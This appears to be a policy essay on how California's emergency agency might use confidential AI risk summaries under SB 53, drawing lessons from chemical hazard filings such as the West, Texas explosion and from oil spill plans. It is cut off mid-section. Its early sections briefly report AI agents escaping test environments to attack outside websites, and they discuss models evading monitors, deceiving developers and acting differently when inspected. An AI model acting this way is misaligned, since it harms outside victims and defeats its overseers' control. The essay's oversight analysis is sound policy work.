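# What a non-specialist agency can do with private AI risk assessments

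## What the agency receives, and under what law

Companies that build the most powerful AI systems assess the dangers of their own models, and until recently they alone decided who outside the company saw the results. Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they make of the risk that a model used inside the company contributes to a catastrophe. The requirement applies whether or not the public can also use the model. This internal-use summary goes to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to fires, floods and earthquakes.

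Cal OES leads the state government's work in every major emergency. It coordinates people and equipment across regions, helps cities and counties plan and train, handles California's requests for federal disaster money and oversees the 911 system. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) reports that the governor proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the agency in 2026–27. Grants and disaster funding accounted for $2.4 billion and 641 positions, emergency management itself for $271 million and 533 positions, and SB 53 for two positions.

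That makes Cal OES a generalist agency, meaning a public body with broad duties and little expertise in the technology covered by the filings it receives. However, it oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which hosts the web portal for SB 53 filings and which the Governor of California (2026) describes as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. *Government Code section 11549.65*, as reproduced by Public.Law, also gives Cal OES the separate task of analyzing, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including threats of mass casualties, and submitting the analysis to the governor. SB 53 does not connect this task to the filings, but the summaries would be an obvious source for the analysis.

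### Frontier models and internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one that learns from broad data, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks. The models behind well-known chatbots are examples. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The European Union's comparable threshold is one-tenth of that. A company that has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. Only large frontier developers have to file internal-use summaries.

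The law does not define "internal use", but it defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except where the third party's main purpose is to help develop or evaluate it. On the natural reading, internal use is whatever a company's own staff and systems do with a model, such as writing code, running experiments, looking for security holes or helping to train the next model. Giving a model to an outside testing firm does not count as deploying it, but the firm's testing is hard to call internal. The duty covers a developer's "frontier models" and is not limited to unreleased ones, so it should also cover a publicly available model to the extent that the company uses it in its own labs.

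An AI model that its developer has not released can still concern an emergency agency. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported on several recent incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' websites. In the simplest case, a company gives an agent a task inside a sealed computer environment, and the agent finds a gap and continues the task outside, against other people's machines. Nobody outside the company needs to have bought the model or even know that it exists, and the victim's first sign of it is the intrusion. An attack on a small website is a nuisance, but an attack on a hospital network or a grid operator could be an emergency of the kind Cal OES exists to manage.

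The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy think tank, noted that the law also reflects a narrower concern that a model may get around its developer's controls. This matters more inside a company, because internal models often have access to code, computing power and other models that customers would not get.

### The duty to file

Section 22757.12(d) of the Business and Professions Code contains the entire filing duty. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" that results from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies and communicates to Cal OES in writing, "with written updates, as appropriate."

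Catastrophic risk has a precise meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident also has to be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
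- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The Legislature excluded harm from information available elsewhere in much the same form, harm from lawful federal activity, and losses in share value. So a summary need not cover, for example, the gradual spread of fraud or a model's effect on jobs, however serious.

Much of what the sentence requires depends on the developer. It covers "any" assessment, so a company that has made none has nothing to summarize. A different provision discourages companies from skipping assessments by requiring them to publish, and comply with, a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Each company's own framework therefore determines how often and how thoroughly it assesses that risk.

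The company also chooses the schedule, and Cal OES does not approve it. The law doesn't define "reasonable" or set a maximum interval, so a developer could propose to file twice a year, or once a year, and Cal OES would have to argue that this was unreasonable without a statutory limit to cite. The closing phrase is also ambiguous, since "written updates" could mean updates to the schedule or updates to the summary between filings. If it means updates to the summary, a developer that discovers something alarming in the second week of a quarter ought to write again at once. If it means updates to the schedule, the developer can wait until the next filing.

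The law describes the content only as a "summary." It prescribes no headings, length or level of detail, and gives Cal OES no express power to ask for the underlying assessment. Cal OES has not publicly specified what a summary should contain. Its portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, reprints the statutory sentence without adding guidance.

Two provisions give the duty some force. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. As worded, this ban covers statements in a confidential summary as well as those on a website. A large developer that fails to transmit "a compliant document" also faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. But the law requires so little of a summary that it is hard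 to see how a court would judge whether one was compliant, and a developer that files two bland but accurate pages probably takes no legal risk.

### Three other streams of information

SB 53 produces three other kinds of document, and it is easy to confuse them with the internal-use summary.

| Document | Who produces it | Where it goes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Cal OES, in confidence | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule |
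| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The developer's website | Review at least yearly; material changes go online within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from the large ones only | The developer's website | On or before release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers; members of the public may also report | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery |

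The framework sets out the thresholds, safeguards and internal procedures a company means to use. The transparency report describes one model at release and, for a large developer, includes summaries of that model's catastrophic-risk assessments. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. Of these documents, only the internal-use summary can alert a public body to a danger from an unreleased model before an incident occurs. Employees who assess or manage these risks also have legal protection if they take concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but this depends on an employee deciding to come forward.

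Incident reports do not replace the summaries, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts once the catastrophe has happened. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks out of a test and hacks an outside company, injuring nobody, could easily fall outside all of these categories. Kuang reported that Governor Gavin Newsom asked in September 2026 for ways to extend incident reporting to such cases. Until the law changes, a summary may be the only filing in which Cal OES would learn of them.

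Cal OES may not be the first to hear of the most urgent incidents either. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in their September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, that police could respond quickly and effectively "in ways OES may not be" able to. The developer still has its 15 days to report to Cal OES. The Legislature therefore did not design Cal OES's role around receiving the first warning of an emergency, and any use the summaries have must come mostly from what the agency does before an incident.

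### How the assessments left public view

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had proposed a stronger one the year before. SB 1047 would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models, made developers hire outside auditors, and required them to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that state rules should rest on empirical evidence. He then convened a group of academics and policy experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues) in June 2025.

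That report recommended "trust but verify," in which companies disclose what they know and others check it. It drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which had concealed its own research on smoking and cancer, and it considered internal deployment as well as released products. Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around these ideas. In a press release of July 9, 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he promised that companies would publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions to protect intellectual property, and report critical incidents to the Attorney General. This plan gave Cal OES no role. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill a week later, 10 to 0.

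According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, the September 2 version of the bill still sent incident reports to the Attorney General. Amendments made three days later sent them to Cal OES instead. They also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and required confidential summaries to Cal OES in their place. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the change to risk assessments as one of thirteen that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Others dropped the independent audits due to begin in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

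The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected. They wrote that filing every three months was unnecessary, without mentioning the clause that lets developers choose another schedule. They also warned that without "ironclad safeguards" at Cal OES, criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain the summaries, making the public less safe. The second concern has some merit, because a detailed account of how a model evades its monitors would help anyone trying to make a model do so. Companies may well write more frankly for a few officials than for the public, too. Committee staff called the summaries "particularly important" because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, and the public transparency reports cover only released models.

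However, under the earlier text, independent researchers, journalists and rival developers could have read the published, redacted assessments and identified the weak ones. Under the enacted text, the only certain outside readers are Cal OES staff with a need to know. If they do not read a summary closely, probably nobody outside the company will.

All of this happened fast. The Assembly sent the bill back to committee because the floor amendments were so extensive. At the September 11 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), each side had two witnesses with two minutes apiece. Within two days both chambers had passed the bill, by 59 to 7 and 29 to 8 according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on September 29, with an effective date of January 1, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). When the Senate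 Budget and Fiscal Review Committee took up the Cal OES budget in March 2026, its staff recorded that, because of the late amendments, the estimates for the bill had left out the cost of this new kind of work for the agency.

### What Cal OES must do with a summary

The law gives Cal OES few express duties. The agency must set up a confidential channel for developers to submit summaries. It must also take all necessary precautions to limit access to staff with a specific need to know and to protect the documents from anyone else. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

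The law does not require Cal OES to read the internal-use summaries. Under section 22757.13(d), the agency "shall review" the critical safety incident reports that developers submit and "may review" those from members of the public, but the section does not mention the summaries. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information, but only about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The law also lets Cal OES and the Attorney General pass incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and it does not list summaries among the documents they may pass on.

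The act arguably implies a duty to read the summaries. Its rule about which staff need to know the contents makes little sense if no one is ever to know them, and it directs that its provisions "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes." It also does not forbid Cal OES to study the summaries, compare them or write to a developer with questions. But an agency with two new positions and an express duty to review another kind of document will reasonably do that first. The act's silence on sharing the summaries is a harder problem. A lawyer could infer from its list of two kinds of report that the Legislature meant to exclude the third, and a cautious official might then hesitate to show a summary even to the governor's office. The need-to-know rule does not settle this, because it does not specify whether someone at another agency can have such a need.

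These gaps also fit poorly with the law's wider purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report one of whose writers has since joined Cal OES, describes that purpose as producing evidence. Policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act early on AI, or leave the public exposed if they wait, so SB 53 has companies supply facts on which later laws can build. If that is the purpose, one would expect the Legislature to be told, at least in general terms, what the summaries contain. Instead, it will get a yearly account of incidents and, unless Cal OES volunteers more, nothing about risks that have not yet led to incidents.

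The law may change. New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. In California, Newsom's order of September 2026 directed the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES to recommend changes, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced on November 18. The recommendations include state baseline standards for all AI developers, mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting, and power for the state to order the shutdown of a model in an emergency. The Legislature has not yet enacted them, so for now Cal OES has to work with the single sentence in section 22757.12(d).

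### Five links between a filing and preparedness

Suppose an agency receives a summary reporting that an unreleased model, which a company's engineers use daily, can gain access to the control systems of water utilities and has twice got past the software that monitors it. Five things must all go right for California to be better prepared as a result. If any one of them fails, the summary becomes an unread filing, meaning a document that an agency receives and stores but that changes no decision.

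1. The summary holds useful content. A sentence to the effect that cyber risk remains within acceptable limits would be no help to anyone. The mention of water utilities would be, and a description of what the intrusion would look like from the utility's side would be better still.
2. It reaches a reader who understands it. The cybersecurity center is a good place for this particular summary to land. Had the danger been a model's skill with pathogens, the same staff would need to find a biologist.
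3. It arrives in time. If the company files once a year, the model may have been at work for eleven months before Cal OES hears of it, and the engineers may already have moved on to its successor.
4. It reaches someone with authority. An analyst who grasps the problem cannot call in the utilities or commit the agency's resources, and has to be able to take the summary to a person who can.
5. There is something to do. Utilities can check that they are able to run their pumps by hand, and the state can work out whom to call and how to deliver drinking water if they are not. If nobody has worked out any such step, the best-informed official in California can only wait.

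## What chemical hazard filings have done for safety and emergency response

Emergency agencies have been in a position similar to Cal OES's before. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), which AIHA's *EPA Revises Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting Regulations* (2026) traces to that disaster. Under EPCRA, American sites that store hazardous chemicals report them every year to a state commission, a local planning committee and the fire department. Few of these bodies employ a chemist. In 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a longer filing for the most dangerous sites.

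### The risk management plan

That longer filing is the risk management plan (RMP). A company must submit one for any site where a single process holds more than a set amount of a chemical on EPA's list of toxic and flammable substances. The threshold for ammonia is 10,000 pounds. Refineries and chemical plants file these plans, as do water treatment works, refrigerated warehouses and farm suppliers.

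The plan centers on a worst-case release. The company takes the largest quantity it keeps in any one vessel and assumes that all of it escapes. For a toxic gas, it assumes the release takes ten minutes on a calm night, when gas disperses slowly. A fertilizer dealer with 34,000 pounds of ammonia in one tank would model a leak of 3,400 pounds a minute. The company then calculates how far the gas would travel before it thinned to a concentration that EPA has set for each chemical. For an explosion, it calculates the distance at which the blast pressure falls to one pound per square inch, which is enough to damage houses. The company draws a circle of that radius around the vessel, estimates how many people live inside it, and notes whether it contains places such as schools and hospitals.

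A worst-case circle can cover a whole town, which gives planners little guidance. So most companies must also describe an alternative release, a more likely accident that would still reach people outside the fence, such as a hose splitting while a truck unloads. In this scenario, the company may factor in safeguards that have to activate, such as automatic shutoff valves.

The rest of the plan covers the site's accident record and precautions. The company lists every accident in the past five years that killed or injured people, caused significant damage or forced neighbors to evacuate or shelter, along with the causes and any changes it made afterward. It summarizes its prevention program, which includes procedures for inspection, maintenance and training. It also states whether its own staff would fight a release or it relies on the fire department, and how it coordinates with local responders.

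How much a site must do depends on the danger to its neighbors. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a notice proposing changes to the program, describes three tiers. Program 1, the lightest, covers processes that have had no accident with effects off site in five years and have no homes, schools or similar places within their worst-case zone. Program 3, the strictest, covers processes in certain industries and those already subject to the federal workplace standard for highly hazardous chemicals. Program 2 covers the rest.

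Companies file their plans with EPA and must update them at least every five years, or sooner after certain changes. State and local planners are entitled to the information, but they don't necessarily read it. EPA's own oversight has also been uneven. Its Office of Inspector General, in *EPA Can Improve Implementation of the Risk Management Program for Airborne Chemical Releases* (2009), found that in ten years the agency had never inspected or audited 296 of the 493 sites it considered high-risk. At 151 of those sites, a worst-case accident could have affected 100,000 people or more.

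### What the accident record can and cannot show

Accidents at these sites have become less common. EPA counted 147 reportable accidents among 12,396 registered sites in 2014 and 81 among 11,510 sites in 2023. The rate fell from about 12 accidents per 1,000 sites to about 7, so the smaller number of sites explains only a small part of the decline in accidents.

The figures can't show whether the filings reduced accidents. Every site above the threshold has to file, so there is no comparable group of sites that did not. The workplace standard, in force since 1992, also required much the same precautions at many of the same plants throughout the period. Plants may also have replaced old equipment or switched to safer chemicals to save money. And companies report their own accidents, so a decline in reporting would look the same as a decline in accidents.

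A different count points the other way. *Industrial Chemical Accidents Rise Amid Safety Rollbacks* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), reports that companies notified the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, of 83 accidental releases in 2021 and 131 in 2025. The Board's count covers serious releases at any industrial site, whether or not the chemical is on EPA's list. It begins soon after the Board started collecting reports, which it did because PEER and its allies had sued, so some of the increase may come from companies learning that they have to report. The two series overlap for only three years and don't contradict each other, but citing just one as the trend in chemical accidents gives an incomplete picture.

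The best attempt to isolate the effect of a requirement relied on differences between states' rules. New Jersey has long required some plants to analyze whether a safer chemical or process could replace the one they use. In 2019 EPA compared accident rates in places with such rules to the national rate, found that they were no lower, and dropped a similar federal requirement. In 2022 it reexamined the New Jersey data and decided that they were not enough to tell whether the rule reduced accidents, because the relevant industries there had between zero and two accidents a year.

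The later reading is sounder. If New Jersey would otherwise have had one accident a year and its rule prevented a third of them, it would take roughly fifty years of records to detect that effect reliably. The catastrophes that SB 53 defines are far rarer than chemical accidents, so California will have to judge whether its filings work by looking at what officials did with them, not by counting disasters.

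### Tier II forms and the committees that receive them

The annual EPCRA report, called a Tier II form, is much simpler than an RMP. The company lists each hazardous chemical it held during the previous year, the type of hazard, the maximum and average amounts, and where on the site it was stored. The usual reporting threshold is 10,000 pounds, but thresholds are much lower for a list of extremely hazardous substances. The form includes no accident scenarios, such as what would happen if a chemical burned or escaped. According to J. J. Keller's *EPA aligns EPCRA rules with OSHA’s HazCom amendments*, forms are due by March 1 and go to the state emergency response commission, the local emergency planning committee (LEPC) and the fire department.

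The LEPC is supposed to use these lists to prepare for emergencies. Its members typically include local officials, firefighters, hospital staff and company representatives, many of them volunteers. EPCRA requires each committee to write an emergency plan that identifies the sites holding extremely hazardous substances and the routes trucks use to deliver them, names people to call, and sets out how to detect a release, warn the public and evacuate. The committee must also provide for training and exercises and review the plan every year. The law did not give the committees a regular budget for this work.

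Reliable counts of the committees doing this work are hard to find. Surveys tend to overstate how many are active, since committees that have stopped meeting are the least likely to respond. EPA apparently expects that some won't take part in planning. In its 2026 proposal, the agency asked how a company should document that its LEPC or local responders were unwilling or unable to take part despite the company's good-faith efforts, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

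Being active is not enough either. The LEPC responsible for West, Texas, where a fertilizer plant exploded in 2013, would have counted as a success in a survey. The McLennan County committee had existed since 1992, met four times a year, and had a written plan with 22 annexes, which officials reviewed annually and formally revised every five years.

### West, Texas, April 17, 2013

A fire broke out that evening in a wooden warehouse at the West Fertilizer Company. Volunteer firefighters from West and several neighboring departments responded. About twenty minutes after the first call, a pile of ammonium nitrate fertilizer in the warehouse detonated. The Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) records 15 deaths, 12 of them among emergency responders, and more than 260 injuries. The explosion heavily damaged nearby schools, a nursing home and an apartment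 complex. The toll could have been much higher if the fire had started during school hours.

The company stored anhydrous ammonia in tanks and ammonium nitrate, a solid, in wooden bins. Anhydrous ammonia can escape as a toxic cloud. Ammonium nitrate is stable in ordinary conditions but can explode if a fire heats or contaminates it.

The company had a risk management plan because ammonia is on EPA's list. Ammonium nitrate is not, so the company's analysis of effects beyond its site considered only an ammonia leak, according to the Chemical Safety Board's preliminary findings. The Board later found no evidence that anyone had shared even this plan with the local emergency planning committee or the fire department.

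The company had also filed Tier II forms every year from 2000 to 2012, sending them to the fire department, the LEPC and the state health department. Every form listed the ammonia, but only the 2012 form listed the ammonium nitrate. That form reported up to 270 tons according to the Board's preliminary findings, and 40 to 60 tons according to the Board's final report. The preliminary estimate was that about 30 tons detonated, so either amount should have been enough to cause alarm.

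The hazardous materials annex to the county's emergency plan was meant to identify every site regulated under EPCRA, but it omitted West Fertilizer because the LEPC had misread the law. EPCRA exempts fertilizer that a retailer holds for sale to its final customer from inventory reporting. The LEPC concluded that both of the company's products were exempt, and told the Board that the state commission had agreed. But the exemption does not cover the separate duty to plan for extremely hazardous substances, which applied to ammonia at 500 pounds or more. The company had reported 34,000 pounds. The exemption also does not cover fertilizer that the seller blends, as West Fertilizer did. EPA had explained the point about blending in a 2010 letter to a trade association, but had published little general guidance.

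The company and the committee did not know each other either. West Fertilizer was not on the attendance list of any LEPC meeting in more than 21 years. Two months before the explosion, the principal of the nearby intermediate school saw a fire at the plant, called 911 and evacuated the children for half an hour. The company was burning pallets and brush and had not told the school. The school district asked for notice of future burns, but the evacuation does not seem to have led anyone to ask what else at the plant might burn.

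### What the firefighters knew

The firefighters had held drills at the site for an ammonia leak, and they understood that a cloud could drift into nearby homes. Some also knew that the company kept ammonium nitrate, but they did not expect it to explode, and no drill had covered it. The company had not given them the manufacturer's safety sheet for the product, and EPCRA did not automatically require it to.

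Their training offered limited help. Lincoln Daily News (2013) reported that at least 20 of West's 29 firefighters had first-level training, which teaches that oxidizers such as ammonium nitrate may explode from heat or contamination. But the Board found that the Texas curriculum for hazardous-materials certification mentioned the fertilizer only twice in 349 pages, both times in lists of hazard classes. The guidebook that most fire crews carry suggested flooding even large fires of this kind with water from a distance, but did not define "large" or "distance".

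The ammonia tanks withstood the blast, according to the Agricultural Retailers Association, quoted in Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal Report Released on West Fertilizer Explosion*. The ammonia release that the company had analyzed and the firefighters had rehearsed for therefore did not happen. The firefighters were killed by the explosion of a different chemical, which the company's filings listed only by name and quantity.

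### Which links broke

Of the five links between a filing and preparedness, content failed first. The company's RMP covered ammonia, not the ammonium nitrate that exploded, and its Tier II form listed ammonium nitrate without conveying that it could destroy a neighborhood. The Chemical Safety Board recommended that EPA add ammonium nitrate to the RMP list, and the Board's *Status Change Summary* (2023) reports that EPA intended to consider this in a future action. A listing would have made the company analyze the explosion, but it would not have ensured that anyone in West saw the analysis, since the ammonia plan apparently never left EPA's files.

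The filing may also have come too late. Tier II forms cover the previous calendar year, so a form for 2012 could have arrived as late as March 1, 2013, less than seven weeks before the fire. According to the Board's preliminary findings, the company filed in 2012, which would have left more time. Either way, the authorities had gone more than a decade without a form that mentioned the product.

The West fire department had the authority it needed. EPCRA gives a fire department the right to inspect any site that files, on request, and the officer in charge at a fire can order everyone back. The national fire code body also advised evacuating from ammonium nitrate fires of "massive and uncontrollable proportions". Firefighters in Bryan, Texas, about 100 miles to the south, had done so in 2009 when a fertilizer warehouse caught fire, and nobody there died or was seriously injured. Local agencies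 wrote up the lessons, but the Board found no record that the West department had asked for the document or received it.

The filing had named the right chemical and reached the right offices, but nobody there both understood what the chemical could do and treated it as their job to act. The LEPC believed that the law let it ignore the site. The fire department had the form, but the Board wrote that "no mechanism ensured that pre-incident drills or inspections were conducted." An informed reader might still have done nothing, or the volunteers might have gone in anyway to protect nearby houses. But a fire officer who had seen the form, known about Bryan and walked through the warehouse would have had good reason to keep the crews back.

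### Athens, Texas, thirteen months later

Something close to that alternative happened on May 29, 2014, when a fertilizer store in the middle of Athens, Texas, caught fire. The building was much like the one in West, with wooden bins and no sprinklers, and it had taken in about 70 tons of ammonium nitrate that day. The fire chief judged that his crews lacked the equipment to put the fire out and that the fertilizer might detonate. He pulled them back and let the building burn while police evacuated three blocks, and later five. The fertilizer did not explode, and nobody was hurt.

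Firefighters in Athens had visited the store repeatedly. They had made the owner keep his diesel tractor out of the building and had removed other products that might contaminate the fertilizer. The chief believed these steps were a major reason the fertilizer did not detonate. The county had expanded its LEPC's work from natural disasters to industrial sites and had put the chief in charge of it. Eight weeks before the fire, the State Fire Marshal's Office had held a public meeting there about ammonium nitrate, one of a series covering all 66 Texas counties with businesses holding 10,000 pounds or more.

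That figure is also the usual Tier II threshold, so the filings probably supplied the list of counties. If so, this is one of the clearest benefits of the forms. They didn't include instructions for fighting the fire in Athens, but the state could use them to decide where to send people who could explain how.

Athens is a single case, and an easy one in some respects. Fires involving ammonium nitrate often burn out without an explosion, a recent national disaster had made fire chiefs across Texas afraid of it, and a television crew had already drawn attention to the Athens store. The city also failed to use its telephone alert system that day, because the chief was busy commanding the response and nobody had decided who else should send the message.

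This kind of attention fades. The Chemical Safety Board asked West's own fire department to plan and train for such fires. The Board's *Status Change Summary* on that recommendation records that the department replied at first but had not answered requests for information since 2016. Tier II forms had existed for almost thirty years when the Board also asked EPA for guidance on how responders should use them in drills and planning, a request described on its *West Fertilizer Explosion and Fire* page.

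### The federal rules in 2026

The explosion prompted an executive order, which led EPA to strengthen the RMP program. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) summarizes what happened next. EPA issued new requirements in 2017, but they were paused and most never took effect. It rescinded or modified some of them in 2019 and restored many in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, and on February 24, 2026, it published a proposal to undo much of it.

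The 2024 rule required refineries and chemical manufacturers to analyze safer alternatives to their processes. They also had to adopt at least one practicable improvement if they were near a similar plant, had a recent accident, or were refineries using hydrofluoric acid for a certain process. The rule required an outside auditor for any site that had an accident. It also required companies to record why they declined safety recommendations and to give nearby residents more information on request.

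Under the proposal, companies would have to analyze alternatives only for newly built processes, and they would not have to adopt the results. Outside audits would either be eliminated or be required only after a second accident within five years. Companies would no longer have to document why they rejected a recommendation. EPA estimates savings of about $235 million to $240 million a year, mostly from no longer requiring the improvements. A small addition that fits the Athens case well would require a company to record which alert system its community uses and whether the company or the local responders will issue the warning.

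EPA mainly argues that the fall in accidents shows that many sites already had successful prevention programs, and that neither the data available in 2024 nor more recent data show that the new requirements reduce accidents. The first point is reasonable as far as it goes, and there is a real case against imposing costly duties on thousands of plants because of accidents at a few. But the appeal to recent data is weak because companies do not have to comply with most of the 2024 requirements until May 2027, so accident figures cannot yet show whether those requirements work.

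Two chemical emergencies occurred within a week in May 2026, one of them at an aerospace plant in southern California where a tank holding around 7,000 gallons overheated. An attorney for the environmental group Earthjustice told Scientific American, in *Back-to-Back Chemical Accidents Raise Alarm over EPA Push to Reduce Oversight*, that EPA was weakening protections before they had taken effect. The Chemical Safety Board, which the administration has proposed to abolish, called EPA's plan "a significant step backwards", according to SEJ's *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy*.

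Spencer Fane reported in August that EPA had received about 31,000 comments and expected to issue a final rule late in 2026. EPA does not appear to have issued it as of early December, and the existing rules remain in effect until it does.

A June 2026 rule also replaced EPCRA's own hazard categories on Tier II forms with the 118 classes and categories that workplace safety law already uses, so a fire department will see the same terms on the form as on the product's safety sheet.

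### What carries over to AI

West Fertilizer's plan covered ammonia because ammonia was on EPA's list. An AI developer's summary will likewise cover only the risks the developer chose to assess. The firefighters' drills show how this can go wrong, because preparing for one accident at a site can make people feel ready for any accident there.

A non-specialist who receives a hazard figure may not know what it implies. "270 tons of ammonium nitrate" should have frightened anyone who knew the chemical's history. A summary reporting that a model completed a certain share of a cyberattack test has the same defect. The fire department could at least have looked up ammonium nitrate, but AI has no equivalent of the 118 hazard categories or the safety sheet, and each developer describes its models in its own terms and against its own thresholds.

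Unclear duties also do damage when no one acts in bad faith. The LEPC and, by its account, the state commission misread an exemption for years, and nobody had much reason to question the misreading because it spared everyone work. SB 53's "reasonable schedule" and undefined "internal use" could lead developers or Cal OES to make the same kind of convenient mistake.

Cal OES has an easier task than a county LEPC in one respect, because very few companies meet SB 53's test for a large frontier developer, while a busy LEPC may receive forms from hundreds of sites. The Athens firefighters learned what mattered by visiting the store and talking to its owner. Cal OES could do something similar with every company that files.

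### What does not carry over

The fire department that receives a chemical plant's Tier II form is the one that will answer an emergency call there, and the people in danger live nearby. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, may run in data centers in several states, and a person or an agent using one can attack a hospital anywhere with an internet connection. If the target is a water utility, the first responders might be its own engineers, in a county where no AI company has ever had an office.

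Chemical accidents also follow known physical laws. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the mass that explodes, so eight times as much fertilizer roughly doubles the radius of damage. A company with modest expertise can therefore draw a circle on a map and count the people inside. SB 53 uses computing power to decide which developers are covered, but no comparable formula links the size of a model, or the computation used to train it, to the harm it could do. A worst-case scenario for AI has to be an argument about what a capable system could do and who would stop it, and two competent analysts could reach very different answers.

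The accident history has no good substitute either. EPA can learn from hundreds of accidents, most of them too small to make national news, which valves fail and which procedures people skip. There is no such record for catastrophes of the kind SB 53 defines. The closest substitute would be a log of smaller failures, such as agents leaving their test environments, but the law requires developers to report only some of these.

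AI models can also change faster than chemical sites. An RMP can stand for five years because the tank, the chemical and the houses around it mostly stay where they are, and an old Tier II form is still a fair guide to what is in the warehouse. A developer can change a model's abilities overnight by giving it new tools or access to another system, so an old summary may be a poor guide even to a model that the company still uses.

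Unlike ammonium nitrate, an AI model might behave differently when an inspector is present. SB 53 covers the possibility that a model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, so an assessment may be wrong even when the company has been careful and honest. A fire chief who walks through a warehouse can see the wooden bins and the tractor, but an official who visits an AI company will see mostly what the company's own tests have revealed.

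## Why required filings go unread, and how to tell

The offices that held West Fertilizer's forms had no duty to judge them. Two federal agencies did have to review companies' oil spill plans, and before the spills of 2010 both approved plans with glaring faults. Banks send the government so many reports about their customers that nobody could read them all. A shortage of staff explains only part of this.

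### Too few reviewers

On July 25, 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge broke near Marshall, Michigan. Control room staff misread the alarms, restarted the pipeline twice and took more than 17 hours to recognize the leak. About 843,000 gallons of crude oil escaped into a creek and the Kalamazoo River. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) put the environmental costs at $1.2 billion.

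The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required Enbridge to have a plan for its worst possible spill, with enough people and equipment on call to deal with it. Operators of pipelines on land send these plans to the Department of Transportation's Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the spill, compared PHMSA's staffing with that of two other agencies that review plans under the same act.

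| Reviewing office | Plans | People | Plans per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHMSA | about 450 | 1.5 | 300 |
| EPA, Region 6 (Texas and neighboring states) | 1,700 | 27 | 63 |
| Coast Guard, Sector Boston | 45 | 7 or 8 | about 6 |

The staffing gap is a little smaller than it looks, because 22 of EPA's 27 people were coordinators who also responded to spills. But both EPA and the Coast Guard inspected sites and ran drills after approving a plan, and PHMSA did not inspect sites.

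On April 1, 2010, Enbridge sent PHMSA its answers to a 16-part questionnaire, in which it affirmed that its own plan was adequate. PHMSA's reviewer asked for nothing further and approved the plan two weeks later without citing any deficiency.

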